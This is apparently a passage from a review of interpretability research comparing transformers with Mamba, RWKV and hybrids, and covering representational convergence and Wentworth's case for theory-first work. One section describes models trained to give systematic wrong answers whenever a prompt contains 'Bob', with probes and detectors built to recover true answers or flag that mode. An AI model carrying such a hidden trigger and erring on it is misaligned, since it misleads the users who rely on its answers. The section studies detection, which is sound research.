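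Each earlier token contributes its own B, multiplied by the A of every token since. One can therefore calculate an implicit weight for each one, and a study that Wang and colleagues cite describes this as a hidden form of attention. But Mamba never computes these weights separately, and they need not add up to one. A transformer can use any earlier token because it stores keys and values for all of them. Mamba stores only its state, so a later token that sets an entry's A to 0 erases everything that entry held.

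The claim "head 5 in layer 3 attends to the previous token" has no literal counterpart in Mamba, because the original design doesn't divide its state into heads and has no attention weights to measure. A researcher can only ask whether some part of Mamba also carries information from the previous token to the current one.

### Steering, lenses and probes

Methods that need only a residual stream are the most likely to work on a new architecture. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three such methods on Mamba and RWKV.

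One was steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. To find the vector, the researchers used multiple-choice questions with one answer that shows a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and one that does not. They subtracted the average activation for the second kind of answer from the average for the first:

v = average(h | behaviour) − average(h | no behaviour)

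They then added multiples of v while the model answered new questions. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. The largest change in the probability of any of the seven behaviours was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. Steering had little effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. In a 7-billion-parameter RWKV, the effects were smaller than in Llama 2 for some behaviours, but more consistent from layer to layer.

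Researchers can also steer a recurrent model by changing its state, which isn't possible with a transformer. Paulo and colleagues took the state RWKV reached after an instruction to write in French and subtracted the state it reached after an instruction to write in English. When they added half of the difference to the state just before the reply, the model answered in French to an English request for a story about dogs. Steering both the state and the residual stream worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

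Their second method, the tuned lens, shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. A simpler version, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to the residual stream h after a middle layer. The tuned lens first applies a correction, Ah + b, fitted separately for each layer to bring its prediction close to the model's final one. In both Mamba and RWKV, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens returned the current token instead of the next one. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score possible next tokens, so a vector that the layers have barely changed gives its own token the highest score.

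The third method is meant to recover the right answer from inside a model when its output is wrong. Paulo and colleagues trained versions of Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob". They then fitted a probe, a simple linear model that predicts the right answer from the activations, on easy "Alice" questions and tested it on hard "Bob" questions. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a true case above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

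The best probe averaged 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM over 11 tasks. On two of the arithmetic tasks, probes did no better than guessing in either model, so the method's successes and failures both carried over. A related detector, meant to flag when a model was in its "Bob" mode, scored slightly lower in Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than in BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

Paulo and colleagues conclude that these tools largely work without modification, but they fitted every vector, lens and probe separately on each model. Their results show that researchers could repeat this kind of study on Mamba, but not that findings about a particular transformer would also hold for Mamba. They also did not test methods for finding circuits.

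### Matching features in Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared the internal representations of the two architectures, using Pythia 160M, which has 12 layers, and a 130-million-parameter Mamba with 24. Comparing neurons directly revealed almost no similarity, so they trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of both models. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature from any layer whose activity correlated with it most.

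To estimate how much agreement one could hope for, they also repeated the matching with a second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model, and with a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed.

| Pythia's features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders on the same model | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia trained from a different seed | 0.76 |
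| Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining the autoencoders alone lowers the average correlation to 0.81. Retraining the language model as well lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. Repeating the comparison with RWKV gave slightly lower correlations but similar results overall. Features also appeared in a similar order across the layers of Pythia and Mamba, at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia tended to have its match around layer 8 of Mamba.

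This comparison has a great advantage over most comparisons between transformers, because it includes the baseline needed in light of Paulo and Belrose's work on unstable dictionaries. It may still understate the effect of architecture, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia. That gives twice as many candidates for each match, which tends to raise the best correlation. But the extra candidates may be near-copies from neighbouring layers, in which case the bias would be small.

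Simple features also account for much of the agreement. More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but Wang and colleagues found that the closest matches mostly respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. Any model that receives these tokens has that information from the start. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the matched features responded to the same theme but were activated most by different examples. Features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Repeating the matching with an untrained Mamba would help show how much of the agreement comes from the tokens rather than from learning.

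Complex features were also harder to match between the two Pythia models, so complexity doesn't explain away that comparison. For more than 60 per cent of Pythia's features, the best correlation was almost the same whether the other model was Mamba or another Pythia. This is good evidence that architecture makes little difference to most of the features that sparse autoencoders can find. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders may miss rarer features, which could differ more between architectures.

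Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report much stronger agreement. They compared the middle layers of the same size of Mamba and a smaller Pythia on ten million tokens of Wikipedia. For each feature in Mamba, they looked for the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity:

J = (tokens that activate both features) / (tokens that activate at least one)

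Nagaraj and colleagues call a Mamba feature aligned if its similarity to its best match in Pythia exceeds 0.35, and 12,285 of Mamba's 12,288 features (99.98 per cent) were aligned. However, the highest similarity for any feature was only 0.41, so even in the best-matched pair, most of the tokens that activated either feature did not activate both. The researchers chose the threshold from the range of scores they observed, without a baseline from random pairs, and acknowledge that it is therefore descriptive. They also acknowledge that the agreement may be inflated because each Mamba feature could match any of the 32,768 features in Pythia's dictionary.

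The narrow range of scores is also a reason for doubt. Two unrelated features, each active on 57 per cent of tokens, would have a similarity of about 0.4 by chance. Features from a good autoencoder are active far less often, but the researchers counted any activation above zero, however weak. If the two architectures shared many single-token features, as Wang and colleagues found, some pairs should also have scored close to 1. The 99.98 per cent figure is therefore weak support for universality.

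Nagaraj and colleagues also looked at the few features without a close match. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish title, while the nearest Pythia feature responded only to the line break after a time in a table. They hypothesize that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting details, but Mamba's smaller dictionary could have the same effect regardless of architecture.

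### Induction without attention heads

Mamba can complete repeated sequences even though it has no attention heads. In "Ada Lovelace wrote to Ada", for instance, the next token should be "Lovelace". Wang and colleagues traced how Mamba does this, using random tokens instead of words and placing the two occurrences of the pair's first token between 8 and 128 tokens apart. They replaced one internal quantity at a time with its value from a sequence that had a different correct next token, then measured how far the score of the original correct token fell.

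Replacing the state in layer 17, just before the second "Ada", reduced the score by 8 to 10 points. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, and most other layers had almost none, though layer 12 mattered somewhat when the two occurrences were far apart. The researchers then found that the information entered layer 17's state at "wrote", the token after "Lovelace", where the short convolution had combined "Ada" and "Lovelace".

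| Step | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Link "Ada" with "Lovelace" | A previous-token head in an earlier layer, at "Lovelace" | The short convolution in layer 17, at "wrote" |
| Store the pair | In the keys and values for "Lovelace" | In the state of layer 17 |
| Retrieve "Lovelace" at the second "Ada" | An induction head in a later layer | A read from the state in layer 17 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm. In Trott's terms, the match is functional, and the parts also play corresponding roles relative to one another. But Wang and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and say they have not yet measured it.

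They call the delay of one token the off-by-one motif. They also saw it in an early study of the name-completion task, where information about each name entered the state at the token after it. They do not know why the motif forms; Mamba could in principle store "Lovelace" without waiting for the next token.

Transformers and Mamba may also differ in how many layers they need for induction. A transformer needs at least two, one to link neighbouring tokens and another to use the link. In Mamba, the convolution makes the link within the layer that stores it, so a single layer might be enough. The two-layer requirement would then come from attention rather than induction itself, and would not carry over to Mamba. Knowing the shared algorithm is not enough to tell how many layers either architecture needs.

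### Attention and memory in hybrids

In a hybrid model, attention and recurrent layers learn from the same text in the same training run, so differences between them can't come from differences in data.

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tested 12 models on problems that require two steps. In one example, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, so the model must identify Alice before it can locate the ball. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of this story into a second story, in which Alice is in the garden, and measured which place became more likely. If the activation already contained the answer, "office" should gain. If it contained the intermediate result, "Alice", the model should look her up in the second story and "garden" should gain. If it contained only a pointer to a line of the story, "kitchen" should gain, because the line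 that placed Alice in the office in the first story places Bob in the kitchen in the second. A fourth place, which none of these accounts predicts, served as a baseline.

Nemotron-H has 52 layers. Only 28 of them combine information from different tokens, and four of these use attention. Just before the last attention layer, the copied activation favoured "garden", so it mainly contained "Alice". Just after that layer, it favoured "office". Attention layers accounted for 95 per cent of the shift to a finished answer. In all five hybrids that alternate attention with recurrent layers, the recurrent layers accounted for no more than an eighth of the shift. (The other models have attention in every layer, so they couldn't have shown anything else.)

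Kale and colleagues conclude that recurrent layers instead carry the intermediate result forward until an attention layer uses it. When they replaced the output of certain recurrent layers with outputs from a story about Bob, the later lookup moved partly from Alice to Bob. They also tested individual attention heads in three hybrids and found that a set of eight did most of the reading, though Granite-H spread the reading over more heads than the others. Earlier studies had found that a small set of heads retrieves information in transformers, so this finding seems to hold in the attention layers that hybrids keep. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which ordinary attention retrieves information but linear attention, a recurrent substitute, helps determine what it retrieves.

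The division isn't complete. Kale and colleagues changed a fact in the memory of the recurrent layers that follow the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, the odds that the model gave the answer implied by the changed fact rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Some recurrent layers can therefore retrieve facts without attention. The odds did not rise in the other three hybrids, and neither architecture nor training explained the difference. A theory that predicted, from a hybrid's design alone, what it will learn would have to account for this.

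Methods can also work on one kind of layer but not the other. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) looks for heads whose output represents the task demonstrated by a few examples in the prompt. To apply the method to Mamba and two hybrids, the researchers treated parts of the state space layers as attention heads. In the hybrids, strengthening the output of such heads clearly improved recall of facts when the heads were in attention layers, but only slightly when they were in Mamba layers. Strengthening the heads in Mamba layers made performance worse on tasks that depend on information in the prompt. Mamba layers may contribute less to these tasks, or contribute in a form that a method designed for attention heads doesn't capture.

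### Circuits shared between vision models

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues trained one dictionary on several vision models at once, so they did not have to match separate dictionaries afterwards. They found concepts, from colours and textures to parts of objects, that were common to models with different architectures, tasks and datasets.

In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended the idea to computations that span many layers. They trained sparse features jointly on pairs of large vision models, then kept only those needed to recognise a particular class, such as "rabbit". A few hundred shared features per pair reproduced 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features existed in both models but were part of only one model's circuit. The models may therefore share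 most of their concepts but rely on them to different degrees.

Training the features jointly encourages the tool to find common ones, so the overlap alone might exaggerate the similarity. It is harder to explain the researchers' other experiment that way, because they used the shared features to transfer a class from one model to another without training the second model further. How much we can learn about architecture from this depends on how different the designs in each pair are, since two models of the same design could share circuits for the same reasons that two Pythia models do.

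Other work keeps the architecture similar and varies the training, and it shows that the resulting circuits can differ. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) compares three vision transformers: CLIP (trained on images with captions), DINO (trained on images alone) and a model trained on labelled images. CLIP had dense connections between concepts in its deep layers, while DINO had stronger connections between its shallow and middle layers. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) finds similar layer-by-layer patterns in CLIP and DINO overall, but the parts of the circuit that respond to written words in an image are much less dominant in DINO.

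### Designs with less evidence

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers developed and tested most interpretability methods on transformers that generate one token at a time. For state space and recurrent models, it lists open questions such as how these models store and update information in their state, whether the state packs many features into few dimensions as activations seem to, and how to trace an effect through a long series of updates. The induction study partly answers these questions for one simple behaviour.

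Diffusion language models are harder to study with existing tools. They start from noisy or incomplete text and revise many positions at once over several rounds, though they may still be transformers inside. Many interpretability experiments replace an activation and measure the effect on the next token, but a diffusion model has no single next token to measure. The survey says that researchers have begun to examine attention patterns and representations in diffusion models, but that the models' mechanisms are still poorly understood.

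Even a modest change to the transformer can make circuits harder to study. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each activation to a few of many small feedforward blocks, called experts. If a researcher replaces an activation in one layer, routers in later layers may choose different experts, so it is hard to tell what caused the change in the output. Some models have 256 or more experts in a layer, which greatly increases the number of possible circuits. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), which studies a mixture-of-experts model called OLMoE, offers the hypothesis that models of this class might all build their circuits on previous-token heads, even if the circuits differ in detail. Researchers would then look for a regularity that fits a class of models instead of trying to reuse an exact circuit.

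### Architecture or text?

Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, using the same tokenizer. They could have similar features because they learned from the same text. Nagaraj and colleagues similarly conclude that the statistical structure of language determines features much more than architecture does. But they did not vary the text, so they can't attribute the similarity to it. The two models also have the same task, similar learning rules and residual streams, any of which might contribute.

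To separate the causes, researchers could train both architectures on each of two very different collections of text, with several random seeds for each combination. If text determines the features, a Mamba and a transformer trained on the same collection should resemble each other more than two transformers trained on different collections. If architecture matters more, the result should be the reverse. The experiment is practical with models as small as those in Wang and colleagues' study.

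Circuits might survive a change of architecture to a different extent than features do. GPT-2 and a Chinese model of the same design learned from different text but used largely the same method to complete names, which suggests that circuits depend less on the exact text than single-token features must. If the training text explained most of the similarity in features across architectures, that would not be disappointing, because a theory of architectures has to specify the data anyway and would be simpler if the list of likely features stayed the same when the design changed.

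Differences between models trained on the same text are more informative about architecture, and the off-by-one motif is the most specific difference found so far. But Wang and colleagues traced induction in only one trained Mamba. Another training run might put the circuit in a different layer, or store each token without a delay. Researchers could retrain Mamba from several seeds, with and without the short convolution. If the delay appears in every run that includes the convolution and in none that lacks it, it is a property of the architecture rather than of one trained model.

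## Do large models converge on the same representations?

Pythia and Mamba learned from the same text, so their similar features don't show whether models trained on different data would also converge. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one has seen only images and another only text. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it both come from the same scene, and on this view a good model of either kind ends up representing the scene itself. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall, with the shadows standing for the training data.

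A representation here is the vector that a layer computes for an input. Two models have similar representations if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other, even if the models use different coordinates. This is a looser similarity than a match between individual features, which researchers look for with sparse autoencoders.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that general-purpose models must do many tasks, and each task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on the shape of the ears, but one that must also recognise breeds, count animals and describe their behaviour has fewer options. Predicting the next token counts as many tasks at once, because text covers many subjects.

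Another reason is that larger networks have more capacity. If a best representation exists, a large network is more likely to be able to express something close to it, whatever its architecture, while two small networks may fall short in different ways. But a large network could also represent the same data in many needlessly complicated ways, so extra capacity might make models less alike. Huh and colleagues' remaining reason addresses this problem. They argue that training is biased towards simple solutions, especially in larger networks.

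Experiments on small networks give these arguments mixed support. Méloux and colleagues found fewer valid explanations for a network when they trained it on several logical functions, as the argument about tasks would predict. But networks that learn modular addition differ in the frequencies they use, and none of the three pressures would favour one set over another that is equally good and equally simple.

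### Counting shared neighbours

To compare vision models with language models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to one model and the captions to the other, then measured how often both models put the same items near each other. For item i, the score is

score(i) = (neighbours of i that both models share) / k

where a model's neighbours are the k items whose vectors are closest to that of item i. The score for a pair of models is the average over all items.

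Suppose k = 5 and the item is a picture of a lighthouse. The vision model's nearest items might be a harbour, a ship, a chimney, a windmill and a church tower, and the language model's might be the harbour, the ship, a storm, an island and a sea captain. The two lists have two of their five items in common, so the score for the lighthouse is 0.4.

Even unrelated models would share some neighbours by chance. Each item has n − 1 possible neighbours, so one of its k nearest in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k nearest in the other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that this is the expected score for unrelated representations. With k = 5 and 101 items, the expected score is 0.05. Huh and colleagues used k = 10, which gives a chance level just below 0.01 with 1,024 items.

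Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better scored higher. The best pair reached 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

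They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were more alike. This result is harder to interpret, because the weaker models may differ from one another as a result of their training images rather than their weakness. Sixty-one of the models were convolutional networks. One of these was untrained, and nearly all the others were trained on different collections of images, some of them artificial.

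### Which measures show the trend?

Gröger and colleagues identified two ways in which larger models can appear more alike when they aren't. Larger models have longer vectors, and some similarity measures rise with vector length even if the contents are random. Larger models also have more layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best-matching pair will tend to score higher by chance.

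To correct for both effects, they shuffled the items so that captions no longer matched images, then repeated the whole calculation, including the choice of the best pair of layers. After hundreds of shuffles, they found the score τ that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceeded, and defined

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score was below τ. For example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, while a perfect score stays at 1.

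They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following Huh and colleagues' set-up. The table gives the correlation between each similarity measure and the language model's ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | Which items are close | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | Which items are fairly close | 0.79 | 0.79 |
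| Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) | The similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | The same, with a built-in correction for sample size | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | How well one set of vectors fits the other after a rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The trend persists on measures based on neighbours but weakens considerably or disappears on measures of the whole arrangement. (The Procrustes figures come from fewer models because the calculation is slow.) Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near one another but not on the overall arrangement. All 204 pairs were still more alike than expected by chance on both kinds of measure, so models share some of the overall arrangement. But there isn't good evidence that they share more of it as they improve, although correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 are compatible with a weak trend.

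*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important contrast is between relations and distances, not between near and far. The researchers connected all the items in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins them all, and counted the links that two models shared. This measure covers the whole collection, yet it also tended to rise with model size. The trend weakened when the shared links also had to have similar lengths, and the trend for shared neighbours weakened under the same requirement.

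The tree scores are only partly independent of the neighbour scores, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may partly explain why the two sets of scores ranked the 204 pairs almost identically. The result about distances is more secure, since Gröger and colleagues also found that models can agree on an item's neighbours without agreeing on how close those neighbours are.

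### Coarse and fine agreement

A sample of 1,024 items contains few close matches for any one item. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in two models just because the sample contains nothing more similar. In a larger collection, its nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same model of car for the language model.

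Koepke and colleagues kept k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, at 10 and enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned images. The score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in enlarged collections, so adding items doesn't automatically lower the score. The score between vision and language models also held steady when k was set to 1 per cent of the collection's size. Vision and language models thus agree on the broad group an item belongs to but not on the most similar items within that group. The "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues describe is also at this coarse level, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1 per cent.

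A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level for 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues accept that agreement is far above chance but reply that identical representations would match at every scale.

They also tested the prediction that language models would keep becoming more like vision models as they improved. Across 55 language models, the trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common sense, but it levelled off for recent models when they used tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this levelling off to Wikipedia's short and noisy captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between similarity and a general knowledge test was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after a language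 model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Similarity had no significant correlation with scores on a mathematics test.

| Models compared | Collection | Score with k = 10 | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language (Huh and colleagues) | 1,024 images with Wikipedia captions | Up to 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Vision and language (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 images with captions written for them | Above 0.3 | 0.01 |
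| Two vision or two language models (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 items | About 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Vision and language (Koepke and colleagues) | 15 million images with web captions | 0.008 | Less than 0.000001 |

Herbst and colleagues used only 1,024 items at a time, so their results restore the trend for coarse agreement but don't resolve the fine disagreement. Better captions don't seem to remove it either. When Koepke and colleagues used another model to write captions of up to 500 words, agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances between items, agreement reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level between two good vision models. Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, it reached 77 to 85 per cent, so the models do share some fine structure.

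### Translation without paired examples

Two models trained on the same kind of data can represent it so similarly that software can translate between their representations. Text encoders turn a passage into a single vector, which search engines use to find similar passages. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* presents vec2vec, a method that learns to convert one encoder's vectors into another's without using any passage that both have encoded. It maps both sets of vectors into a shared space, where the two vectors for the same passage nearly coincide.

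For one pair of encoders, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors translated by its method, vec2vec, were closer to the right target than to any other 99 per cent of the time. An older matching technique never achieved this, even though its translations had an average cosine similarity to their targets of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for vec2vec (1 means the same direction). A translation can therefore point in roughly the right direction and still be useless for identifying a passage.

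This is stronger evidence of a shared arrangement than a neighbour score, because without paired examples the method can use little except the shapes of the two sets of vectors. It applies to text encoders, so it fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that models of the same kind of data agree in detail.

### Similar representations, different circuits

Neighbour scores compare the results of a computation, not its steps. If a Clock and a Pizza used the same frequencies to add modulo p, they would place the numbers on the same circles and score 1 at that stage, even though they then combine the numbers differently. Two Clocks with different frequencies would place different numbers next to each other and could score badly, even though they use the same method.

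The usual procedure also discards information about circuits. Huh and colleagues averaged each language model's vectors over all the tokens in a caption, which obscures the order of tokens that an induction head depends on. They also kept only the score for the most similar pair of layers, so two models can score high even if their other layers differ greatly.

Models that perform well need not have similar representations either. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that ordinary training tends to split what should be one function into redundant pieces and to tangle those pieces with unrelated ones. Koepke and colleagues cite this work by Kumar and others as evidence that networks can behave alike with different internal representations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two representations may be indistinguishable on observed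 data but respond differently to an intervention. This matters for circuits research, which relies on interventions.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) looks for a similar gap in language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in the layers that process the input, before they reach a decision, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Untrained models had a CKA score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The paper concludes that learning makes models less alike. However, Gröger and colleagues showed that unrelated random networks can get high CKA scores when they receive the same inputs, so the untrained models' score may be partly an artefact, and the conclusion needs a calibrated comparison.

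Some evidence suggests that models also share more than an arrangement of inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) calculates, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The directions in language and vision models roughly match after a single rotation, which the researchers fitted on a subset of the words. They then rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to the activations for part of an image in a model that handles both images and text. The second model named a different object there, so the two models use these directions in similar ways. But many models that handle images contain a language model, so this transfer is less surprising than one into a model trained only on images. The transfer also tests only how a direction affects the output, and different circuits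 could produce the same direction.

### A theory of the data

Huh and colleagues' account of where convergence leads says almost nothing about architecture. They imagine a world made of separate events, and a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. Given enough data, a flexible enough network and a world that is smooth enough, the best representation f satisfies

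f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose cups appear in 1 per cent of scenes, saucers in 1 per cent, and both in 0.5 per cent. They occur together 50 times as often as they would if they were unrelated, and the natural logarithm of 50 is 3.9. For two unrelated objects, the logarithm would be zero. The network therefore gives cups and saucers more similar vectors.

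If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for words. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same table of similarities, and the formula does not depend on whether either model is a transformer. Like the work on natural latents, the derivation starts from the structure of the world and predicts what a network will represent. If it held for real models, much of an architecture-level theory would be a theory of data, and would apply to both transformers and Mamba.

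Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs, and used the formula to arrange the colours in space. They then arranged 20 colour words by the distances between their vectors in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour. Co-occurrence in images and learning from text can produce similar structures, at least for a property as simple as colour.

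Real data violate the assumption that each event has one picture and one description. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that an image can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information pictures and words share limits how similar their representations can be. Longer captions increased similarity in their experiments, as this would predict, but the plateau Koepke and colleagues found suggests that missing detail explains only part of the difference. The formula also ignores order, since P(a, b) equals P(b, a). A language model has to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so even a perfect table of co-occurrences would leave out much of what it needs to learn.

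Koepke and colleagues attribute the coarse agreement between vision and language models to overlapping internet data, whereas *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) describes the models' training collections as disjoint and finds that the models' shared structure matches human judgements. Both descriptions can be accurate, because people photograph and write about many of the same things even when the files are different. If so, the models may be converging on what people choose to record, which is not quite the same as reality. Researchers could test this by training both kinds of model on collections that change how often certain objects appear together. If the agreement comes from the data, the similarities in the models' representations should change to match.

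The existing comparisons cannot rule out that shared architecture causes some of the convergence. Nearly all the vision and language models in the main experiments were transformers, and *Convergence Without Understanding* attributes part of the similarity between language models to their shared design. Huh and colleagues add that researchers tend to build systems that imitate human reasoning and suit the available hardware, which could make models alike for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world.

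Even if data determine which things a model represents as similar, architecture could still determine how the model uses those representations. Co-occurrence statistics might predict that a model will associate "Ada" with "Lovelace", but they would not predict that a transformer retrieves the second name with an attention head, or that Mamba stores it one token late.

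## Why might abstract foundations have to come first?

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers first chose what to measure in a trained network, such as neurons, attention heads, dictionary features or nearest neighbours, and the result often depended on that choice. Some top-down researchers expect this to continue until a theory identifies the right things to measure. Others want a theory of reasoning and decision-making, because they doubt that anyone can recognise these processes in a network without first knowing what they are in general.

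### The ontology argument

In this debate, an ontology is a way of dividing something into parts and kinds. Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that researchers choose an ontology for a network when they should discover one. His slogan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". A network and its training environment determine which divisions work, so a researcher who picks one because it is easy to measure will usually pick badly.

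He gives the example of a company that divides a project between a team that piles up rocks and a team that tests widgets. The teams coordinate only on the budget and office space. The widget testers decide to pay someone to take the rocks away and to install a machine that shakes the whole building. Neither plan affects the budget for office space, so their manager doesn't consult the other team. The manager wrongly assumed that the two jobs could affect each other in only a few ways.

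Wentworth thinks polysemanticity, in which one neuron has several unrelated meanings, is a symptom of choosing the wrong units of analysis. He expects the same problem with directions in activation space and with the simple components of weight matrices that researchers edit to change a fact a model has learned.

The wrong units can also make a simple system look complicated. Wentworth imagines someone who describes a network as a decision tree, needs an enormous tree, and concludes that nobody will ever understand the network. The same can happen with the rule "x is greater than y" for whole numbers from 1 to 100. A tree that can only compare x or y with a fixed number at each step needs at least 199 endpoints to get every case right, while a tree that can test x − y needs two.

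Wentworth thinks that approximate units are good enough if the approximation holds in every situation that matters, and that such units exist. He used to accept the common reply that the world is endlessly complicated, so any unit will mix several meanings. He now wants definitions of concepts to be as robust as a guarantee of zero mutual information. If engineers only ensure that a device's stray radio signals have zero correlation with its secret internal signals, an adversary could still recover the secrets from subtler statistical patterns. If they ensure that the two have zero mutual information, no analysis of the radio signals can reveal anything about the secrets. Wentworth also points out that biologists have found a great deal of regular structure in evolved organisms, which once seemed too messy to understand.

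Sparse autoencoder dictionaries are unstable, so many of their features must depend on the tool, which partly supports his complaint. But Gerasimov and colleagues found a more stable structure beneath the unstable features by measurement, without a theory of abstraction. Polysemanticity may also have a more ordinary cause. If a network represents more properties than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several.

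The modular addition example supports both sides. Researchers found the waves by working bottom-up, examining weights, but could recognise them only because they already knew the trigonometry. Defenders of abstract work similarly argue that someone who had never heard of formal logic would be unlikely to discover it by studying the neurons of a mathematician at work.

### What the theory is for

Wentworth's preferred plan for making an advanced AI safe is to find its internal concepts, use them to express a good goal, and write that goal into the part of the system that searches for plans. This requires a reliable translation between the system's concepts and people's, so researchers would need an exact description of both, not just a correct list of the system's parts. A label such as "honesty" isn't enough, because researchers wouldn't know whether the network's concept matched the human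 one in unfamiliar situations.

He therefore studies natural concepts in the environment separately from how trained systems represent them, and he looks to theories of training for the latter. He hopes the two lines of work will meet in a "grand theorem" stating that certain structures in a system tend to match natural concepts in its environment. Interpretability researchers would then know which structures to look for in a network and what those structures represent.

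Some readers of his plan doubt that a system's goals will be in one place where they can be edited. They expect an AI's values to be spread across the whole system, as a person's seem to be, and think that replacing them could be as hard as building a new mind. Others reply that people can plan for goals they don't hold. An honest person asked how to rob a bank can produce a plan about as good as their plans for anything else. This suggests that the ability to plan is at least partly separate from the goals it serves, though it doesn't show that the separation would last through years of learning and reflection.

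### Whether understood parts add up

Another argument for starting with theory is that understanding the parts of a system may not be enough to understand the whole. Wentworth points out that each neuron and weight in a network is already very simple, so if explanations of the parts automatically combined into an explanation of the whole, nobody would need interpretability. He thinks the successes so far, such as edge detectors and the waves in modular addition, come from circuits small enough for people to take in at once, and that the approach breaks down in larger ones.

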